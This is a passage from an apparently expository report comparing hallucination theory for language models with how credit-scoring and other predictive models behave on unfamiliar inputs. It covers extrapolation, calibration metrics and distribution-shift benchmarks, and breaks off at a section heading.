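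For a predictor that returns only a label, the theorem is close to a truism, because the error rate can't be lower than the lowest the predictor's design allows. But it does show that a short list of possible answers doesn't prevent errors when the inputs don't separate the cases. If a model has no information about a person, opt(G) is one half and the bound becomes 1 − 1/C. The model will then be wrong 99.7% of the time about the person's birthday, about 92% of the time about the month, and half the time about which half of the year it falls in. These rates differ only because the number of options differs.

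The theorem counts errors regardless of how confident the model was, so it doesn't show that yes/no predictors confabulate. Also, opt(G) may be close to zero if the model's design can capture the pattern in the data. The singleton bound doesn't carry over to credit scoring, because it depends on facts being arbitrary. Knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's, but borrowers with similar debts and incomes tend to default at similar rates, so a lender can usefully estimate the risk of an applicant it has never seen.

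Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, call a model innovative if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. When the training data are all true, a model can't hallucinate without innovating. They prove that a model that innovates will also, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more data alone won't eliminate hallucination while the model still innovates. The proof assumes that true statements are a tiny share of all possible ones, and that the training data make no unseen statement more likely to be true than any other.

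If "this applicant will default" counts as a statement, a credit model innovates whenever it labels a new applicant, which is what lenders want it for. But both assumptions fail for credit models. Either "will default" or "will repay" is true of each applicant, so half of the possible statements are true. The applicant's debts and income also make one of the two likelier, so a credit model can innovate and still be right most of the time.

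### Outcomes that are partly chance

These theorems all assume that a statement is either valid (in V) or an error (in E). But two borrowers can submit identical applications, and then one defaults and the other repays. "An applicant with this form will default" then belongs in both V and E, which the proofs don't allow. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. If a user asks about phones but means landlines, an answer about mobile phones may be wrong, though nothing in the question or the answer shows why. They connect such cases to aleatoric uncertainty, which can't be reduced.

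One way to make the theorem work here is to treat each borrower as a separate question, with a definite answer that depends on facts missing from the form. The lender's model then lacks information it needs, just as the trigram model has no access to whether the sentence began with "She" or "He". If 5% of the borrowers with a certain form default, the best rule labels all of them "will repay" and is wrong for 5% of them. Under the theorem, this error counts as a shortcoming of the model's design, although no design could do better with the same form.

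A model that drew its labels at random, with calibrated probabilities, would do worse, because it would label a random 5% of these borrowers as defaulters and be wrong in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of cases. But a model that only reports a 5% risk for everyone in the group does not seem to make an error.

### Reporting and choosing

Suppose a model has no information about Adam Kalai's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. If it reports all 365 probabilities, nothing in the report is false, and nobody with the same information could do better. A single date drawn from that distribution and given as the answer will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The calibrated distribution is the same in both cases, so the falsehood comes from choosing one date and omitting its probability.

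The most important difference between a language model and a scoring model seems to be that a scoring model outputs its probabilities, while a language model uses them to write text. Kalai and Vempala make a related point about phone keyboards, which should suggest "sandwich" and "salad" after "tuna" because people often type those words. A model that uses the same probabilities to write about a named person's lunch will produce a false story. Language models could in principle express their uncertainty too, but Kalai and colleagues note how unnatural it would sound: "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

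The difference also explains why low calibration error doesn't imply few hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues describe an imaginary model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence, so its calibration error is zero even though its hallucination rate is 100%. A second imaginary model answers every question correctly, also with 0% confidence, so it never hallucinates but has the worst possible calibration.

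The probabilities a model reports can also be wrong. A model that put a 90% probability on Kalai being born on 3 July, without any supporting information, would be badly overconfident even if that were his birthday. The lender's 5% scores were too low in the year when 10% of those borrowers defaulted.

### From a score back to an assertion

A model's probability estimate protects users only if they see it. Suppose the birthday model gives 3 July a 0.3% chance and every other date slightly less, and the software displays only the most likely date. The user sees "3 July", just as they would if a chatbot had made it up. Similarly, a film recommender with a slot for a "top pick" fills it with the highest-scoring film, even if the chance that the user will like it is only 4%.

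A cut-off does this to yes/no predictions. Say a lender gains $1,000 if a borrower repays a loan and loses $10,000 if they don't. Lending is worthwhile if (1 − *q*) × 1,000 is greater than *q* × 10,000, where *q* is the risk of default, so the lender should refuse anyone with a risk above 1/11, or about 9%. It would be right to refuse applicants with a 12% risk, although 88 out of 100 of them would have repaid.

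If the model is calibrated and the lender's software records the reason as "risk above 9%", the record is correct. If the software records "will default", or shows a red flag that staff read that way, the record is false for 88 of those 100 people. The model and the decision are the same in both cases. A vendor could therefore have good evidence that its probabilities are calibrated and still sell a product that presents false statements about people as certain.

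### What the grading rewards

Developers of language models have had a strong incentive to make them answer even when they are unsure. A benchmark that awards one point for a correct answer and none for anything else scores "I don't know" the same as a mistake. Any guess has some chance of earning the point, so abstaining is never the best strategy. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only a little.

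Their *Nature* article includes results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

GPT-5-mini is less accurate than o4-mini, but it would score higher if each wrong answer lost a point, with −4.8 points per 100 questions to o4-mini's −56.2. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in every question. With a penalty of *L* points, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 50% for a penalty of one and 75% for a penalty of three. When they told both models that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed more often and was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

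Developers of scoring models can use measures that reward accurate probabilities. If *q* is the stated probability of default, the Brier score for a loan is (1 − *q*)² if the borrower defaults and *q*² if not. Log loss is −ln *q* if the borrower defaults and −ln(1 − *q*) if not. Lower is better for both. If the true probability is *r*, the expected Brier score is (*q* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*). Only the first term depends on *q*, and it is smallest when *q* equals *r*, so a model's expected score is best when it outputs the true probability. Expected log loss is also lowest when *q* equals *r*.

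For a group in which 5% of borrowers default, three possible statements of the risk would score as follows:

| Stated risk | Correct labels with a 50% cut-off | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 0.0491 | 0.240 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.0475 | 0.199 |
| 40% | 95% | 0.1700 | 0.531 |

Accuracy is the same in all three rows because each model labels everybody "will repay". The 5% prediction scores best on the other two measures, but its advantage over 1% is small, and a lender would need several hundred loans with known outcomes to see it reliably.

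Training on log loss is not enough to make a narrow model safe. Base language models are trained on log loss too, and in the theory this is why they are calibrated and also why they generate false birthdays. A good scoring rule makes a model's probabilities calibrated, but it does not affect how a product uses them.

The benefit can also disappear earlier, if developers train several models on log loss and then keep the one with the best accuracy or ranking. Accuracy doesn't distinguish a stated risk of 1% from one of 40%, and a pure ranking measure ignores the size of the probabilities. Scoring rules also reward honest probabilities only on the kinds of cases that developers score, so they don't guarantee them far from the training data or after conditions change.

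### Blind spots in the training data

The Good–Turing estimate has a more direct use for narrow models. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, use it to ask how much of a model's future work will involve situations that its data barely cover. They divide the possible situations into states *x*, each with a probability *P*(x) of coming up in use. *N*(x) is the number of times a state appears in a sample of *n* cases. The blind-spot mass at a threshold τ is the total probability of the states that appear fewer than τ times:

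B(τ) = sum of *P*(x) over all states with *N*(x) < τ

With τ = 1, this is the probability of meeting a state that isn't in the data. The Good–Turing estimate of it is the number of states seen exactly once, divided by *n*. Suppose a lender groups 10,000 past loans by occupation, region and purpose. If 1,500 of the loans are the only one in their group, about 15% of new applicants will come from groups with no past loans. The model will give these applicants scores that look like all the others. The lender can estimate this percentage before using the model, without waiting for any outcomes, provided that future applicants resemble past ones.

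Pal and colleagues applied the idea to wrist sensors that recognize physical activities and to 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis code. In both cases, states with fewer than five examples made up 94.9% of the total, so about 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code that appeared fewer than five times. Pal and colleagues take the match between such different fields as evidence that poor coverage is a general property of machine learning in use.

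This conclusion goes too far, because the result depends heavily on how finely one divides the states. In a public set of activity recordings, Pal and colleagues first used 14 activities as the states, then split them by the sensor's tilt into 44, and then by the intensity of movement into 78. The blind-spot mass rose each time, although the recordings were the same. With fine enough divisions, every case is unique and the figure reaches 100%. They also calculated their results from sample frequencies rather than the Good–Turing formula. Sample frequencies give unseen states a probability of zero, so the results leave out the cases that Good–Turing is meant to estimate.

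Poor coverage also needn't mean poor predictions. Pal and colleagues split a model's accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on covered states + B × accuracy on blind ones

A model's overall accuracy is, by definition, the average of its accuracy on blind and covered cases, weighted by the share of each. Suppose the share of blind cases, B, is 95% and the model is right about 95% of covered cases. If it is right about 90% of the blind cases, its overall accuracy is 90%. If it is right about half of them, its overall accuracy is 52%. For birthdays, we can calculate the accuracy on blind cases in advance because it is no better than chance. A credit model may do nearly as well on a rare combination of occupation and region as on a common one, if the same patterns of debt and income hold there. To find out, the lender would have to compare the model's predictions for thinly covered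 groups with whether those borrowers repaid.

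## Theory: what predictive models output far from their training data

How well a model handles cases that its training data barely cover depends partly on what its formula does there, which differs between kinds of model. Suppose a lender uses logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, and the fitted log-odds of default are −2 − 0.5x, where x is the applicant's income in standard deviations above the mean. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. The model gives an applicant with x = 2 a 4.7% risk of default. It gives an applicant with x = 10 a risk of 0.09%, even if nobody in the training data had an x above 3.

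The data support the formula up to 3 standard deviations. Beyond that, the model extends the same line, so each further standard deviation still multiplies the odds of default by 0.61. The resulting score has the same format as any other and looks more certain than most.

The prediction could also be badly wrong. Suppose the mean income is $50,000, the standard deviation is $30,000, and an applicant who earns $35,000 types an extra zero. The correct income would give a risk of 14.8%. The mistyped income of $350,000 gives x = 10, and the model rates the applicant as safer than any customer the lender has ever had.

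### Trees and Gaussian processes

A decision tree uses a series of thresholds to sort applicants into final groups, called leaves, and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each leaf. If the last leaf covers x above 2.5, and 3% of its training cases defaulted, an applicant with x = 10 also gets 3%. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) explains that when a random forest, which averages many trees, extrapolates, its output stays close to the values of the nearest training samples. For the mistyped income, 3% is less wrong than 0.09% but still far too low.

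Predictions that level off are wrong when the trend continues. In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned 100 school mathematics problems into tables, trained models on the rows with smaller answers and tested them on the rows with the largest. The four tree-based methods could not output anything above the largest answer in training, and got at most 0.2% of the test answers right. Similarly, a tree that predicts a growing company's sales will never predict a new record. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) calls this an important limitation for forecasters.

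A Gaussian process starts from a prior, which consists of an expected value and a kernel. The kernel specifies how closely the outcomes at two inputs should resemble each other. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, describe a common choice in which the resemblance decays exponentially with distance. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the only observation is an outcome of 2. With a kernel of k = exp(−d²) at distance d, the prediction is 2k and its standard deviation is √(1 − k²):

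| Distance from the observation | Prediction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Far from its data, the model returns to the prior, and its uncertainty, shown in the third column, returns to its original level. The prediction alone wouldn't show that the model has returned to the prior, because 0 is an ordinary value.

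That warning is only as reliable as the prior. In one of Johnson and colleagues' tests, the Gaussian process predicted buckling from 40 examples. Its typical error was 17% of the outcome's standard deviation, but its 95% intervals were on average only about 4% of a standard deviation wide, even though the test cases were within the range of the training data.

### Why neural networks become more confident

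Many neural networks consist of units called ReLUs. Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between zero and a positive value, the whole network is a linear formula. The switches divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own formula.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this to prove that such classifiers become arbitrarily confident far from their data. Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The regions are convex, so a straight path can't leave one and come back. There are finitely many of them, so the path must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. In that region, the score of class k is

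f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are fixed. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of the others by a margin that grows in proportion to α. The network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so the leading class's probability approaches 100%. The lender's logistic regression is the simplest case, with a single region. A ReLU network can bend where it has data, but far enough out it is just as straight.

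The theorem requires that no two classes have the same coefficients v_k in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. It also requires inputs without an upper limit, such as income. Pixel brightness has an upper limit, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images.

The effect still shows up in images. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a network reported 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. Most of the scaled images had impossible pixel values. But when the researchers moved those values back into the permitted range, each of the four networks still reported more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images.

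Two standard precautions fail here. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by a constant, which doesn't stop the margin between them from growing without limit. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't help either, because these answers have high confidence.

Hein and colleagues instead trained networks on noise as well as real images, and penalized confidence on the noise. The stronger version of the method searches near each noise image for the variant that makes the network most confident, then trains the network to be less confident on that variant. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on ordinary noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, without hurting its accuracy. On photos from the related CIFAR-100 set, which show things outside its ten classes, its confidence stayed at 76.4%. The scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3,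 so the network still became highly confident, but farther from its training data.

### Attempts to fix it

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, prove that treating a network's weights as uncertain keeps a yes/no classifier's confidence below a fixed limit, even if only the last layer's weights are treated this way.

If the slope of −0.5 in the lender's model has a standard error of 0.1, and the −2 is treated as exact, the log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.1x. The approximation that Kristiadi and colleagues use divides the log-odds by √(1 + π(0.1x)²/8). At x = 10, this raises the predicted risk from 0.09% to 0.26%. For very large x, the log-odds and the divisor both grow in proportion to x, so their ratio levels off and the risk never falls below about 0.03%. The theorem holds, but the predicted probability of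 repayment can still approach 99.97%. Assuming more uncertainty about the weights would lower this limit on confidence, but it would also lower confidence near the training data.

In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig acknowledge that such networks can still be overconfident, because the variance grows only with the square of the distance from the training data. They add a Gaussian process whose variance grows with the cube. The divisor applied to the log-odds then grows faster than the log-odds themselves, so the probability returns to 50%. For a yes/no classifier this is maximum uncertainty, but a lender that refuses anyone with a risk above 9% would treat the applicant as high-risk and refuse them.

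Other designs change the output without indicating uncertainty. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that a network with GELUs, a smooth alternative to ReLUs, also diverged on both sides of its data. A layer norm, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard size, can prevent this. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single layer norm keeps the expected output bounded in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. In the paper's experiments with ordinary networks, the output soon leveled off outside the data, much as a tree's does. That could stop a controller from sending an extreme voltage to a robot arm, but it doesn't indicate that the input was unfamiliar.

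A more direct solution is a second output that measures how much training data lay near the input. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a model of how single cells respond to interventions, has such an output, and its documentation restates a proof that the measured "evidence" falls to zero far from the data under certain conditions. This measure applies to an individual case, whereas the Good–Turing estimate gives the share of all future cases that will be unfamiliar. This kind of measure can also fail, and Hein and colleagues cite findings that generative models, which also estimate how typical an input is, sometimes rate inputs from outside their classes as highly typical.

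### Features that stop working

An input can be unlike the training data even if none of its values is extreme. Suppose that income x and savings s, both in standard deviations above the mean, were always equal in the lender's records. The formulas −2 − 0.5x and −2 − 0.5s then give every past applicant the same score, and testing on similar applicants cannot distinguish them. For a high earner with little saved (x = 2, s = −2), the first formula gives a risk of 4.7% and the second 26.9%.

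D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets a network's initial weights, then determine which model the developers get.

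They distinguish this from an older problem with spurious features, which track the outcome in the training data but not when the model is used. In a case they cite, a model for diagnosing skin lesions relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink did predict the diagnosis in those images, so a model that ignored it would have done worse on the test. Under underspecification, a model that ignores the spurious feature does just as well on the test, but nothing in the training favors it.

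D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. They also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Two of these had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth. A hospital using the fifth camera could not have told from the original tests which of the two to trust.

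The closest case to a credit model is a set of 15 models that predict kidney injury from hospital records. On the standard test, they scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. D'Amour and colleagues then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. These details mostly reflect how hospitals schedule their work, though they also carry some medical information. After the changes, the models did worse and their scores varied more. Two models with the same design but different random seeds mostly changed their decisions at different moments or for different patients. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day did equally well on the standard test, so that information wasn't necessary for the original scores.

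This disagreement could serve as a warning, like DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays. A lender could train several credit models with different seeds and look for applicants for whom their predictions differ. D'Amour and colleagues note that such ensembles are effective at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They would help less with the surgical ink, because it is a useful predictor in the training data, so every copy would probably learn to rely on it and the copies would tend to agree.

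### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, learns from millions of synthetic tables instead of one company's data. A user then supplies a table of past cases with known outcomes and a new case, and TabPFN returns a prediction without further training. Its target is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

where D is the user's table and θ is a possible rule behind it. This is an average over all the rules, weighted by how plausible each is given the table and the synthetic data. A model that computed it exactly would become less certain wherever the plausible rules disagreed, which should often happen far from the data.

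TabPFN only approximates this average. *TabCUQ* (2026) lists general reasons why such a network may miss its target, including limits in its design and imperfect optimization. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific reason. The past and new cases in the synthetic tables always come from the same source, so training never penalizes the network for its outputs on cases from elsewhere.

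Nguyen and colleagues write that TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL, "can fail silently". They report 14 changes of data, and in seven of them accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. The largest drop was 83.5 points, on forest cover data. Accuracy fell by 11.6 points on Waterbirds, a set of photos in which the background is a spurious feature that usually matches the type of bird. It fell by 2.8 points on credit default data and rose by 9.4 on one set of income data. All seven harmful changes remained harmful for a version of TabPFN trained on synthetic data that change over time.

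Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) found smaller effects in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*. They tested nine models on three datasets, including one on home-equity loans. On out-of-distribution data, the models usually ranked cases slightly less well, with scores falling by at most 0.06 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. Models trained on real tables were no more robust than the others. But a ranking measure can't show whether the models' probabilities were overconfident.

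On Cheng and colleagues' mathematics tables, TabPFN got 39.5% of the answers right to the nearest whole number when rows were similar to the training data, but only 7.8% when the answers were larger. Its predictions for the larger answers still followed the trend, with a median R² of 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Increasing the table from 128 rows to 2,048 raised accuracy on the larger answers by only 0.4 percentage points. The 128 rows contained enough information to solve most of the problems, since a program that searches for formulas solved 72 of the 100 completely from the same rows.

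These near misses resemble an invented reference with a plausible author and year, but a sales forecast that is off by 1% is still useful, while a slightly wrong reference doesn't lead the reader to a source. Cheng and colleagues scored only single-value predictions, so their results don't show whether TabPFN's stated uncertainty grew with its errors.

### Can the model represent the gap?

A language model asked for a birthday it has never seen outputs a date, because a date usually follows such a question. The lender's model outputs 0.09% for x = 10 because it extends its line to that point. Each model fills a gap in its data with whatever its form makes likely, and the result looks like any other answer. In this respect, the lender's model resembles a language model that confabulates, as do trees and ReLU networks.

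The narrow model's failure is worse in one respect. A calibrated language model's probabilities still reflect the uncertainty about a birthday, even if the answer omits them, but the logistic regression's probabilities become more extreme as inputs move farther from the training data. A lender could inspect every coefficient in the formula and find no sign of a gap in that data.

A Gaussian process and a network with a measure of evidence can both represent the gap, because each can report a second number alongside its prediction. *TabMGP* (2025) points out that TabPFN doesn't by itself return the uncertainty about an underlying quantity, such as the true default rate among similar applicants, although further queries to the model can extract it. In all these cases, the second number helps only if the lender's software passes it on.

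A lender can also add a crude check to any model by comparing each feature of an application with its range in past applications. This would catch the mistyped income but miss the high earner with no savings, whose income and savings are each within the normal range. Catching that applicant would require checking combinations of features, and with dozens of features on the form, nearly every applicant has a new combination.

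## Controlled experiments: calibration when the data change

Researchers test how well a model's probabilities match outcomes on unfamiliar cases by training it on one population and testing it on another whose outcomes they already know. For example, they could train a model on a lender's 2013 loans, use it to predict which 2016 loans would default, and compare the predictions with the lender's records. Many of these experiments report the same measure of calibration, which has serious weaknesses.

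### Expected calibration error

Suppose an analyst sorts 1,000 past loans into bins by stated risk, then compares the average stated risk in each bin with the share of borrowers who defaulted:

| Stated risk | Loans | Average stated risk | Defaulted | Gap | Gap × share of loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 600 | 4% | 6% | 2 points | 1.2 |
| 10–20% | 300 | 14% | 20% | 6 points | 1.8 |
| 20–30% | 100 | 25% | 40% | 15 points | 1.5 |

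The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |observed rate − average stated probability|

Here it is 1.2 + 1.8 + 1.5 = 4.5 percentage points, usually written 0.045. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero.

A reliability diagram plots the observed rate in each bin against the predicted probability. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every bin lies on the diagonal. These three bins lie above it because the model underestimated the risk. For a classifier with many classes, researchers usually bin cases by the probability of the predicted class and plot how often that prediction was right. Bins below the diagonal then indicate overconfidence.

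The average gap is 4.5 points, but the gap among the riskiest borrowers is 15 points. Errors inside a bin can also cancel. If half the borrowers in the first bin had a stated risk of 2% and defaulted at 6%, and the other half had a stated risk of 6% and defaulted at 2%, that bin would show no gap.

A low ECE doesn't make a model useful, since a model that predicts the overall rate for every case has an ECE of zero. ECE is also small in absolute terms when the outcome is rare. If 1% of users click on an ad, a model that predicts a probability of zero for everyone has an ECE of only 0.01.

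On small test sets, ECE tends to be too high. In a bin of 20 cases with a true probability of 50%, chance alone will make the observed rate differ from 50% by about 9 points on average. ECE also depends on the number of bins and how the analyst draws them, so comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies.

### Overconfident networks

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes/no tasks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that this was no longer true of newer, larger networks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, an old five-layer design had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%, and a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

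In theory, average log loss is lowest when predicted probabilities match the true ones, but they explain that training minimizes it only on the training examples. Once a large network classifies nearly all of those examples correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while log loss on the same images got worse, so developers who watched only accuracy would have kept training.

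A simple remedy, temperature scaling, cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. It divides the network's raw scores by a constant, which developers choose using labelled examples kept out of training. This doesn't change which class ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. But Guo and colleagues assumed that these examples and the test images came from the same source as the training data.

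Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, dropped that assumption. They distorted CIFAR-10 test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They also trained a network on 37 million examples to predict clicks on ads, and simulated a change in the data by replacing some categorical features with random values. The table gives the ECE across all the altered versions of each test set. An "ensemble" averages the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starting points.

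| Data | Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Photos | Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Photos | Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| Ad clicks | Ordinary network | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Ad clicks | Temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Ad clicks | Ensemble | 0.044 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

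Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortions grew stronger, whatever the method. Good calibration on ordinary test data did not usually mean good calibration on distorted data. Ensembles held up best on photos. The ad model is closer to the narrow models that companies use. Its calibration was worse with temperature scaling than with no correction, and ensembles made almost no difference to its ECE. However, scrambling features at random is a crude imitation of how advertising data change.

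### Newer image models

Some newer models don't follow this pattern. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that older image classifiers became less calibrated on shifted images, as in 2019, but the calibration of current ones stayed stable and sometimes improved. On familiar images, the current models were typically underconfident.

Initial underconfidence may explain part of the improvement. Suppose a model assigns 75% confidence to its predictions on familiar images and is right 85% of the time. If a shift reduces its accuracy to 75%, its ECE falls from 0.10 to zero even though its confidence hasn't changed. If a larger shift reduced its accuracy further and its confidence still didn't change, the model would be overconfident.

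Cancellation is probably not the whole explanation. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) compares classifiers trained from scratch with classifiers adapted from foundation models, which are already trained on large, general datasets. The adapted classifiers were substantially better calibrated on shifted images. They also had better Brier scores, which reflect both accuracy and calibration. A further test suggested that the gain came from the earlier training rather than the models' size.

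Foundation models can still fail badly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests such models on satellite images. Under heavy cloud, one had an ECE of 0.400, and temperature scaling left it at 0.403 because the temperature was fitted on clear images and contained no information about clouds. Replacing the last stage with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud without much change in accuracy, which fits the theory that a Gaussian process becomes less certain away from its data.

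### Which shifts do the most damage in tables?

Credit scores and most models of customer behavior use tables, not images. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 yes/no prediction tasks. In each task, the test cases came from a different group than the training cases. These are some of the changes in accuracy for well-tuned tree-based models:

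| Prediction | What differs in the test | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A pupil's next answer is correct | School | −34.5 |
| A borrower repays a home-equity loan | Estimated risk level | −22.6 |
| A patient dies in intensive care | Type of insurance | −6.3 |
| A person has diabetes | Race | −4.5 |
| A person votes | Region | −2.6 |
| A worker earns at least $56,000 | Region | −1.3 |

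Methods designed to withstand shift did not eliminate the losses. When they narrowed the gap, they did so mainly by lowering accuracy on familiar data. Models that were more accurate on familiar data were generally more accurate on the new group too, and Loza and colleagues found the same relation in the tabular foundation models they tested in 2026.

The size of the loss correlated with the change in the base rate, at about 0.7. Gardner and colleagues found no clear link between the loss and shifts in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, using their own benchmark, WhyShift. Its current version covers 172 pairs of training and test populations from eight datasets, and shifts in the relation between inputs and outcomes were the most common kind of shift.

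The two results can be reconciled, because when the relation shifts, the base rate usually changes too, as it did in the lender's bad year. An analyst who measured only the base rate would find its changes strongly linked to the errors, although the change in the relation caused both. Gardner and colleagues say that nearly all real shifts are mixtures.

Accuracy is also especially sensitive to the base rate. A model that labels every borrower "will repay" is 95% accurate if 5% default and 70% accurate if 30% do, though it is no worse at telling borrowers apart. A change in the base rate probably explains part of the 22.6-point fall in accuracy on the home-equity task, since the ranking measure fell much less, by at most 0.06 for Loza and colleagues' newer models.

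*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compares the two kinds of shift more directly, using nine datasets from the two benchmarks. Both TabPFN v2 and XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, were less accurate when the relation shifted than when only the inputs did. The two kinds of shift occurred in different datasets, so some of the difference may reflect harder tasks. Still, shifts in the relation seem to do more damage, and checking the inputs cannot detect them.

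### Do the probabilities in tables hold up?

TableShift and its successors of 2025 and 2026 report accuracy or ranking, so they don't show whether calibration holds when the data change. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues measured calibration in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024). They trained models on the earlier periods of ten real datasets and tested them on later ones. On the later data, three tree-based methods had average expected calibration errors of 0.133 to 0.161. The original TabPFN averaged 0.083, and a version trained on synthetic data that change over time averaged 0.062.

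This is a clear advantage for TabPFN, but the comparison may be somewhat unfair to the trees. Helli and colleagues chose every method's settings by how well it ranked cases, not by how accurate its probabilities were. The datasets were also small. The version of TabPFN built for drift had a higher ECE on familiar real data, 0.103, than on later data. This probably reflects chance rather than a real improvement over time, since the familiar test sets were small, each only a tenth of the earlier data.

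*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test. The researchers trained three kinds of model on about 135,000 loans that the American company LendingClub made in 2013, then tested them on about 293,000 from 2016. They set their thresholds and rules for interpretation before looking at the results.

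The models' ranking held up, and its score on the usual measure, where 0.5 is chance, rose slightly, from between 0.61 and 0.65 to between 0.62 and 0.66. But the probabilities were well off, with ECEs of 0.071 to 0.081. As in the lender's bad year, the default rate had risen, in these real records from 15.6% to 23.3%, or 7.7 points. The errors were about as large as if the models had gone on predicting the old rate.

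Adding a single constant to all the log-odds reduced the ECE to between 0.005 and 0.029. Shoeibi and colleagues needed the 2016 outcomes to choose that constant, so no lender could have made the same correction when the loans were new.

It is unclear why the default rate rose. The data include only loans whose outcome was settled by some undocumented date. A loan that defaults can be settled early, whereas one repaid on schedule takes its full term, so defaults may be overrepresented among the 2016 loans because those loans were younger. If so, part of the shift is an artifact of how the data were compiled. A lender who trained or tested a model on such records would still get probabilities that were just as wrong.

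Calibration doesn't always decline steadily with time. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) reports an experiment in which the average ECE of click predictions was 0.0083 on the first day, 0.0096 on the second, and 0.0071 and 0.0073 on the next two, although errors were expected to grow with each day after training. The models predicted too few clicks on Sunday and Monday and too many by Wednesday. A correction based on Monday's clicks would therefore have raised Wednesday's predictions, which were already too high. This reversal did not recur in a second experiment with a different training period, so a company couldn't plan for it.

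### Language models on the same measure

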